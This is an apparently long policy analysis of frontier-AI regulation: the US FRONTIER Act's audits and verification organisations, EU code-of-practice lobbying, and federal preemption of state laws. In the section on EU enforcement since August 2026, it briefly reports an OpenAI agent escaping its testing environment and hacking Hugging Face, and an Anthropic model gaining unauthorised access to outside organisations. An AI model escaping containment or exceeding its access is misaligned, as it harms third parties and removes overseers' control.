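In Illinois, the auditor's report must state whether the developer complied with the framework rules and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even the larger penalty is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. The audit's main value to the public is therefore the evidence it gives the Attorney General,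 who would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account.

These audits should do little harm to small competitors. A developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer, with about $17 million in yearly revenue, must have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. If an audit cost $1 million a year, it would equal 6 per cent of that developer's revenue but add only 0.3 per cent to its AI spending.

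Like other compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check a developer against a framework it wrote itself, but the bill limits this weakness. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, so it could not quietly delete a promise before an audit. The House text of the bill also forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, though the developer may pay for the audit. The developer would publish the report with redactions and send it to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it.

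The bill is weaker on testing the model. A framework would have to cover how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, but the yearly audit would only check that the developer followed its framework. For most large developers, nobody outside the company would have to judge whether the safety measures were good enough.

### Private regulators in competition

For the largest developers, the bill does require that decision, and it must come from a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The idea goes back to a proposal first released in 2019 by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that AI governance has two gaps. First, legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements. Second, when industry standards bodies do the technical work,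 private organisations settle questions of value that belong to elected governments.

Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to produce better tools. A private bank regulator might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and they doubt that the public sector would build such tools. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that designs and runs its own tests of frontier models, is some evidence against that. Hadfield and Clark also see an advantage in scale, because one private regulator could hold licences from many countries.

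The IVO system has attracted support from groups that usually distrust regulators. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill doesn't lock technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

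But the FRONTIER Act departs from Hadfield and Clark's model where they thought government mattered most, in setting the goal. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety measures make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In simple form, the risk is acceptable if

B > p × H

A model passes if its expected benefit (B) is greater than the probability of a catastrophe (p) multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do (H). Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 2 per cent. Two honest IVOs might estimate the probability at 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent and so reach opposite verdicts, and nobody has a reliable method for deciding which estimate is right.

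The formula also favours popular products. A model that hundreds of millions of people use has a larger B than an equally dangerous model with few customers, so its developer could take more risk and still pass. Wider use gives more people a chance to misuse the model, but a model that escapes its developer's control may be just as dangerous with few customers. The bill doesn't say how to count benefits that go mainly to the developer and its customers when the risk falls on everyone. The Under Secretary could settle some of this in regulations on the minimum requirements for assessments. Otherwise private firms would make the choices that Hadfield and Clark wanted to reserve for public officials.

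### Paying regulators to be strict

Private regulators also need a reason to do expensive work that their clients may dislike. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled this problem with evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread as players copy the more successful ones. In their model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to work safely.

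Suppose good testing costs c per company, the government's reward to the regulator is g, and companies behave safely only when they face good testing. A careless regulator spends nothing and detects nothing.

If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good regulator deters its companies from taking risks, catches nobody and loses what it spent on oversight. A careless regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies learn to take risks. Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays every regulator unless the government finds that it missed something. A good regulator then earns the payment minus its costs.

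How well this works depends on the government's own ability to find mistakes. If officials discover a share q of the cases that careless regulators miss, a careless regulator keeps its reward the rest of the time and earns (1 − q)g on average. Good testing pays better only if

g − c > (1 − q)g, which means q > c/g

If good testing costs $2 million and the reward is $5 million, officials must discover more than 40 per cent of the missed cases. Raising the reward lowers that percentage, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous rewards can lead to overregulation when the risks are low.

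Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out the fix. This is a good rule, but officials might discover an IVO's mistake only after a disaster.

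Finding mistakes sooner would take staff and money. The July bill appropriates nothing for the Under Secretary's office (Parshall 2026, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, an earlier draft gave the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for the centre. By Bova and colleagues' reasoning, cutting the government's capacity would weaken the private regulators too.

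Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose to be certified by a government-authorised private body, and would then be protected from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government would authorise several bodies so that they could try different approaches, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Regulation would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds.

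The public would give up more under this plan than under the FRONTIER Act, whose official summary in July listed no protection from lawsuits. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, as Merck had to do in the litigation over Vioxx, and a certificate from a careless private body would prevent that in misuse cases. The plan also could not bind a developer that preferred to risk being sued.

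### Five clients

Regulatory markets depend on competition for customers, but Parshall estimates that only roughly five developers would have to hire an IVO. Bova and colleagues' model, by contrast, has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and it matches companies with regulators instead of letting the companies choose.

If three IVOs split five clients as evenly as possible, two would have two clients each and the third would have one. Losing a client would cost each of the first two about half its income from this work, and the third all of it. From the start, IVOs would be in the same weak position as the credit rating agencies that depended on a few investment banks for business rating mortgage securities.

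The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition would encourage excellence, because no developer wants to hire a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid a verifier known for being strict. A verifier that was too lenient could lose its licence, but only if officials caught a mistake, perhaps years later, whereas a harsh report would lose it a client within months.

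If a single IVO assessed all five developers, none of them could threaten to switch to another. But the IVO would have no competitor pushing it to improve, and the government could hardly revoke its licence without stopping the assessments altogether. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty in 2005, when they chose not to try KPMG.

IVOs could become less dependent on developers by finding other customers, such as insurers or companies in other industries. But they might sell consulting to the developers they assess, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, which would worsen their conflict of interest. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs report their sources of funding. It also requires Congress's audit agency, the GAO, to report every year on whether IVOs are still independent of the industry.

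Auditors who are both expert and independent are hard to find. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that engineers who used to work at major AI companies will found IVOs. These engineers would know where to look, but they may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. The bill would require IVOs to audit their own staff and leaders for such ties.

### Who could do the work today

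No federal independent verification organisations (IVOs) exist, because Congress hasn't passed the law that would license them. Nobody keeps an official count of qualified evaluators. Roughly a dozen organisations have tested leading developers' models before release, though the number depends on how much testing counts.

Outside auditors get their funding from different sources. METR, an American non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, relies on donations. It doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, has combined grants with paid work for developers. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking skills, announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million from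 investors, and sells its services to the developers. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

Most of the private evaluators specialise in one danger, and none does the whole job the FRONTIER Act describes, which includes judging a company's governance and monitoring as well as its models. The bill would let an IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for the result, so a small biology laboratory could contribute without becoming a full auditing firm. Large accounting firms could also enter the market by hiring or contracting technical experts. But building a workforce takes time, and the bill allows only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

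Donations make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees but don't give it a right of access. Developers can still decide what an unpaid evaluator sees, how long it has and whether to invite it again. Contact between an evaluator and a developer's staff can also be sensitive. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

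### The November revisions

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would guarantee evaluators access to what they need and require them to recommend corrections. The government would assign evaluators to developers, and the bill would provide for corrective orders.

Having the government assign IVOs to developers would do the most to solve the small-market problem. A developer could no longer punish a strict IVO by hiring another, so even an IVO with two clients could be strict with both. Assignment was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, and it resembles the board that Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings in 2010. But the Gujarat reform also paid auditors from a common pool. If developers still negotiate fees with their assigned IVO, they could delay payment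 or limit the budget for a difficult assessment. A compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB, the audit industry's overseer, would avoid this.

Assignment would also give officials a new power they could abuse. An administration in a dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could send it the most hostile evaluator and give a favoured competitor the gentlest. A random draw among qualified IVOs, with a fixed term for each assignment, would prevent most of this. With only two or three IVOs to draw from, a developer could still guess who would come next but could do little about it.

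The July text already gave an IVO an incentive to recommend fixes, since doing so could protect its licence. A duty to recommend corrections would strengthen that incentive and also leave a record. If an IVO told a developer in March to restrict access to a model's weights, and a thief stole them in June, officials and courts could see that the developer had been warned.

Corrective orders would fill a gap between advice and emergency powers. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the July bill lists fines for developers that break its rules and emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks, but it mentions no order that would make a developer fix a serious weakness before the danger became imminent. An IVO could therefore report the same weakness every six months while the developer ignored it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors similarly noted problems repeatedly without forcing the bank to fix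 them, although they had the power to act.

The strength of these changes will depend on details the bill must settle, including who issues a corrective order, how a developer can challenge it and how long the developer has to comply. The bill must also say whether assignment covers the yearly compliance audits. If it covers only IVOs, developers below the top tier would keep choosing their own auditors.

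## Developers' part in writing the rules

Auditors can only be as strict as the standards they apply, and AI developers help write many of those standards. Some critics say developers use their influence to weaken safety rules, while others say the leading developers want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. The best evidence for the first claim comes from Europe, where campaigners obtained confidential lobbying papers while experts were still drafting the rules.

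### Who drafted Europe's code of practice

The EU AI Act sets out general-purpose AI developers' duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to the code of practice. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) report that thirteen scientists led the drafting from September 2024, and that nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups took part.

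Participants did not have equal access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, reports that the companies whose models the code would cover had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations attended crowded meetings where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. According to the investigators' sources, participants were promised the minutes of the developers' workshops but never received them. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

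Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount. Consulting developers separately also made sense, because they know how their tests work and what a requirement would cost. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) openly lists the workshops among its sources of feedback. But without the minutes, nobody else could check or answer what the developers had said.

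The Commission also hired three organisations with ties to developers to help run the process. One of them, the consultancy Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties may be a political problem but are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they had less influence than the drafters.

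Developers' strongest leverage was probably the choice of whether to sign the code. Signing was voluntary, and some officials judged the code's success by how many large companies signed, so a company could threaten to stay out unless the text changed. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one campaigner told the investigators. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its bargaining position, because the AI Act binds every developer that sells in Europe, and those that don't sign the code must show that their own methods work equally well. Nemitz and Oueslati also reported that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting.

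### What changed between drafts

The clearest sign of lobbying is a change to the rules on discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks that they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers that asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list. The third draft, in March 2025, made this change. The copyright rules also became looser. Developers no longer had to check datasets collected by others, only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

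Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern" that drafts of the code on AI models were weakening the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code* explains that the drafters made the change on discrimination because a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They wanted the companies that build applications to answer for those that violate people's rights. The AI Act partly supports them, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so legislators did not mean to exclude such harm altogether. The final code still leaves fundamental rights off its fixed list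 of risks, but it requires developers to list other systemic risks their models could pose. This restores part of the duty but leaves much of the judgment to the developer.

EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the code, according to Dawn. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, recommending the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

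Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems (Tech Policy Press, *EU rules for general-purpose AI model developers are ready*). The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models.

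### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta still has not signed. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. They also belong to a taskforce on how to apply the code, so their influence continued after the drafting.

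The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The Commission says it prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before using these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

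That approach has become firmer since a series of accidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests. A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

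So the office is using its powers against companies that helped to write the code, which a thoroughly captured regulator would be unlikely to do. It may not succeed. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. In October the Commission was still drafting its procedure for fines. The draft would restart the five-year limit on bringing a case after each of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. That would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by outlasting the investigation.

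Developers also keep some control over what the rules mean in practice. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still partly decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare them across companies without dictating them.

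### The delay for high-risk systems

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, through a part of the Digital Omnibus that took effect in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European executives had asked for two years, so they got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models.

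*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's Omnibus proposals with the positions of large technology companies. A match suggests influence, but the Commission had another reason to delay parts of the AI Act, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The delay also postpones the pressure on customers to prefer large suppliers. The same package tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images.

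### OpenAI's blueprint for Congress

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The law would turn the parts that the California, New York and Illinois laws share into national duties and displace state laws on the same risks. Once the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

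Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the blueprint's testing requirement would bind developers least when the centre was busiest. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, and the centre has two teams that each need a month per model. It would receive an average of 2.5 models a month and finish two, so a fifth of the models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests more funding, or a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission.

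Khan worries even more about who writes the tests. Under the blueprint, the centre would develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," Khan writes. Developers' expertise is hard to do without, so Khan would let them contribute but have the centre publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could also assess them itself rather than wait for a private auditing industry to develop.

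In response to the complaint that such rules protect incumbents, the blueprint says the framework should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" and reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that this depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, and the blueprint settles neither. Its definition of safety is also convenient for OpenAI, because it covers catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control but leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which impose more everyday costs on a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

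The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show that Congress has not simply adopted OpenAI's terms. The developers also disagree with one another, since Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

### What businesses put in writing

American agencies also ask the public for comments before they write rules, and anyone can read the replies. These comments are one place to check whether companies are overwhelming officials with technical information, as the theory of information capture predicts.

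Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. They dropped more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed form letters, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted every source that each comment cited, and the researchers compared types of commenter with an equation of the form

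log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × (log of word count − average log of word count)

Here a is 1.39 and b depends on who wrote the comment. For a business b is 0, so a typical business comment of average length cites e^1.39, or about 4, sources. For a university b is 0.88, which multiplies the number by 2.4. Applying the same calculation to each group gives:

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of average length |
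|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Most of the sources that businesses cited were websites.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture. That is a fair but narrow reading, because they counted citations, and information capture can work through facts that only the company has. For example, a developer's statement that a proposed test would take its engineers six months cites nothing, and officials can't easily check it. The study may also have classified technical reports on company websites as websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at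 more than three times the rate of businesses, so some of the industry's evidence may have come through them.

The study also can't show what effect the comments had, because many of the consultations have not led to rules. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can get private meetings also have less need to make their case in public comments. But the results undercut companies that call for "evidence-based" policy, since businesses in the sample supplied less evidence than universities and campaign groups did.

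### Influence outside the public file

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about the other channels of influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials treat as the problem. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research and nine named information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interview counts reflect informed opinion and don't measure how much each channel achieves.

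Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own safety work, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. An official who already has a company's test results may see less need to order independent tests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that attention to existential risk has often displaced action on existing harms. But companies' safety work can also give regulators methods they lack. Whether it displaces regulation depends on whether officials can demand the results, repeat the tests and act on a failure.

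### The charge that safety is a strategy

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and said it could create an oligopoly with control over policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control*.

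Both men have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and rules that raise start-ups' costs could reduce the value of investments in them. Lonsdale also runs an investment firm, but he owns a stake in Anthropic and would profit if the rules protected it, which makes his criticism a little more credible. The worry extends beyond investors. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article in the left-leaning New Republic, favours regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

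Dario Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to the revenue exemptions that Anthropic supports and to the tens of thousands of start-ups among its customers. He argued that harming them would make no commercial sense. This is a good answer about start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that train rival models or publish open weights, which Anthropic would gain from keeping out of the market.

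The companies' record on bills does not fit well with the charge that leading developers want strict rules to exclude rivals. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. According to the AI Now Institute, Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential and was lobbying against it only fifteen months later. Anthropic withheld its support until lawmakers had weakened the bill, then wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this". Elon Musk supported the bill, despite owning xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

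SB 53, which passed the next year, required much less. Anthropic endorsed it, and industry groups opposed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of separate state rules. In New York, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. Large developers have mostly accepted rules once they required little beyond what the companies were already doing.

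Developers' political spending is divided. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. By September, Lonsdale was complaining that people close to both AI companies were funding campaigns for stricter rules.

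### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires a shift away from the public interest that the industry deliberately helped to cause. The claim that leading developers have captured policy by winning strict rules doesn't meet this standard, because no American law yet imposes heavy duties on small developers at the request of large ones, and the state laws reserve their main duties for the largest companies. Sacks's fear about future thresholds could still come true, but a forecast can't prove that developers have already captured policy.

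There is more evidence that developers have weakened rules. Companies openly opposed SB 1047, and Newsom's veto suited them. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Members of Congress from his own party also opposed it, citing the state's economy. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without it. He then appointed experts whose report helped to shape SB 53. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI start-up, so the advice was not entirely independent of the industry.

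The EU code comes closest to meeting the standard for proving capture. The AI Act, which the industry did not write alone, provides a measure of the public interest, the lobbying papers show intent, and the text changed in the way Google and Microsoft had asked. It is less clear that lobbying caused the change, because the drafters had their own argument for it, about downstream companies, and the Trump administration and a Commission keen to cut regulation were also pressing for a lighter text. If industry pressure did cause the change, this looks like weak capture, because Europeans are still better off with the code than without it. The remedy would then be to restore what was lost during drafting.

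A stronger test would compare every request the drafters received with what they did about it. If they accepted 20 of 50 changes that developers wanted and 5 of 50 that campaign groups wanted, for example, that would show unequal influence. Researchers could then check whether the accepted changes moved the code away from the AI Act and whether the drafters had planned them anyway. The Commission could make much of this possible by publishing the written submissions and the missing minutes of the developers' workshops.

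## Overriding state laws and exempting developers from antitrust law

Some large developers also want relief from existing laws. OpenAI has asked Congress to override state laws on frontier AI, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a waiver from antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Granting either request would remove an existing check on developers, so the public would gain only if its replacement were at least as strong.

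### Pressure on the states

A federal law can override state laws by setting a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can set a higher one. Federal airline law is a ceiling that stops states from regulating fares at all. Most recent AI proposals would create a ceiling over at least some state laws.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law, so the states kept their powers unless a court ruled against them.

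The administration could still pressure state legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026 that failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator, though voters may have chosen him for reasons other than the bill.

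In March 2026, the White House proposed its own plan for Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, calling such development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and child protection. They would also keep control over zoning and their own use of AI.

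### What each proposal would leave to the states

| Proposal | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Possibly some federal money | All their laws, unless a court strikes one down |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically about developing any AI model, for three years | General laws, injury lawsuits, rules on release and use |
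| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on the same frontier risks as the federal law | Laws on other subjects, such as privacy |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Power to add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on those who deploy and use AI, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws, to an extent the senators have not published | Unknown |
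| FRONTIER Act update, November 2026 | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Stricter rules |

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, not just frontier models. It defined development as everything a developer does before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A state could not have required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities during training. But the draft preserved state laws on deployment, so a state might still have been able to ban the release of models that failed a test, though courts would have had to decide where development ended.

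Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. It said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

In return, the draft let state attorneys general sue large developers for breaking its audit rules. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore end the state's case by filing a weak case of its own and settling it cheaply, if the settlement counted as binding.

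The draft also protected the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess developers. If a model that an IVO had assessed was involved in a catastrophe, injured people could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the federal rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. State injury law would otherwise have given IVOs a reason to be careful. The official summary of the July bill lists no such immunity.

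The freeze on state laws would have expired after three years, and states would have regained their powers. The IVO system, the federal check that had partly replaced those powers, would have expired at the same time.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI, a legal research group, thought the draft should not pass, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

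The July FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. According to Rep. Lori Trahan, its preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state could probably still require developers to be able to shut down their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. According to the summary, states could not impose "new" obligations, but the clause also targets the existing California, New York and Illinois laws. The summary mentions no expiry date, so this narrower ban might last longer than the June freeze. ARI responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

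OpenAI proposes copying the duties that state laws share into federal law and then overriding the state laws, a plan it calls "reverse federalism". The plan would use rules that legislators have already debated and companies have accepted. But it would stop states from building on each other's laws, as Illinois did in 2026 when it built on California's 2025 law by adding yearly outside audits. Developers that opposed a new requirement would need to block it only in Washington.

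Stan reports that the senators drafting a bill with a duty of care also want to override state AI laws. A duty of care and a power to block releases could benefit the public more than the state laws do, but nobody can judge whether they would until the senators publish the bill.

The update that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, summarised on November 19 would make the federal rules a minimum, as would the SAFE AI Act. Illinois could then keep its audits, and another state could adopt stricter rules. The update conflicts with the White House's wish to stop states from regulating AI development.

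### Does a patchwork hurt small companies?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that small companies can't afford to follow many different state laws. Let f be the cost of complying with the first state's law, n the number of states with a law, and d the extra cost of each additional one. The total is

C = f + (n − 1) × d

The number of state laws matters less than how much they differ. Suppose the first law costs a company $200,000, each additional one costs $100,000, and 20 states have laws. The total of $2.1 million is 10.5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 million and 0.02 per cent for one with $10 billion. If the laws were so similar that each additional one cost only $5,000, the total would be $295,000, or about 1.5 per cent of the small company's revenue.

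The state laws on frontier safety differ little, and their main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The patchwork argument is therefore weakest for the laws that OpenAI and the July bill would override. Small companies are more likely to struggle with differing state rules on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring, and the proposals would mostly leave those in place. The June draft would have helped small companies somewhat more, because it would also have overridden California's law on training data, which has no exemption for them.

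A better argument for a ceiling is that one large state can end up making policy for the whole country. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest law everywhere. People in Texas could then be affected by a California law, but they can't vote out California's legislators. Congress could deal with this by overriding a particular state law that proved harmful, instead of banning future laws before anyone knows what they contain.

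### The value of several enforcers

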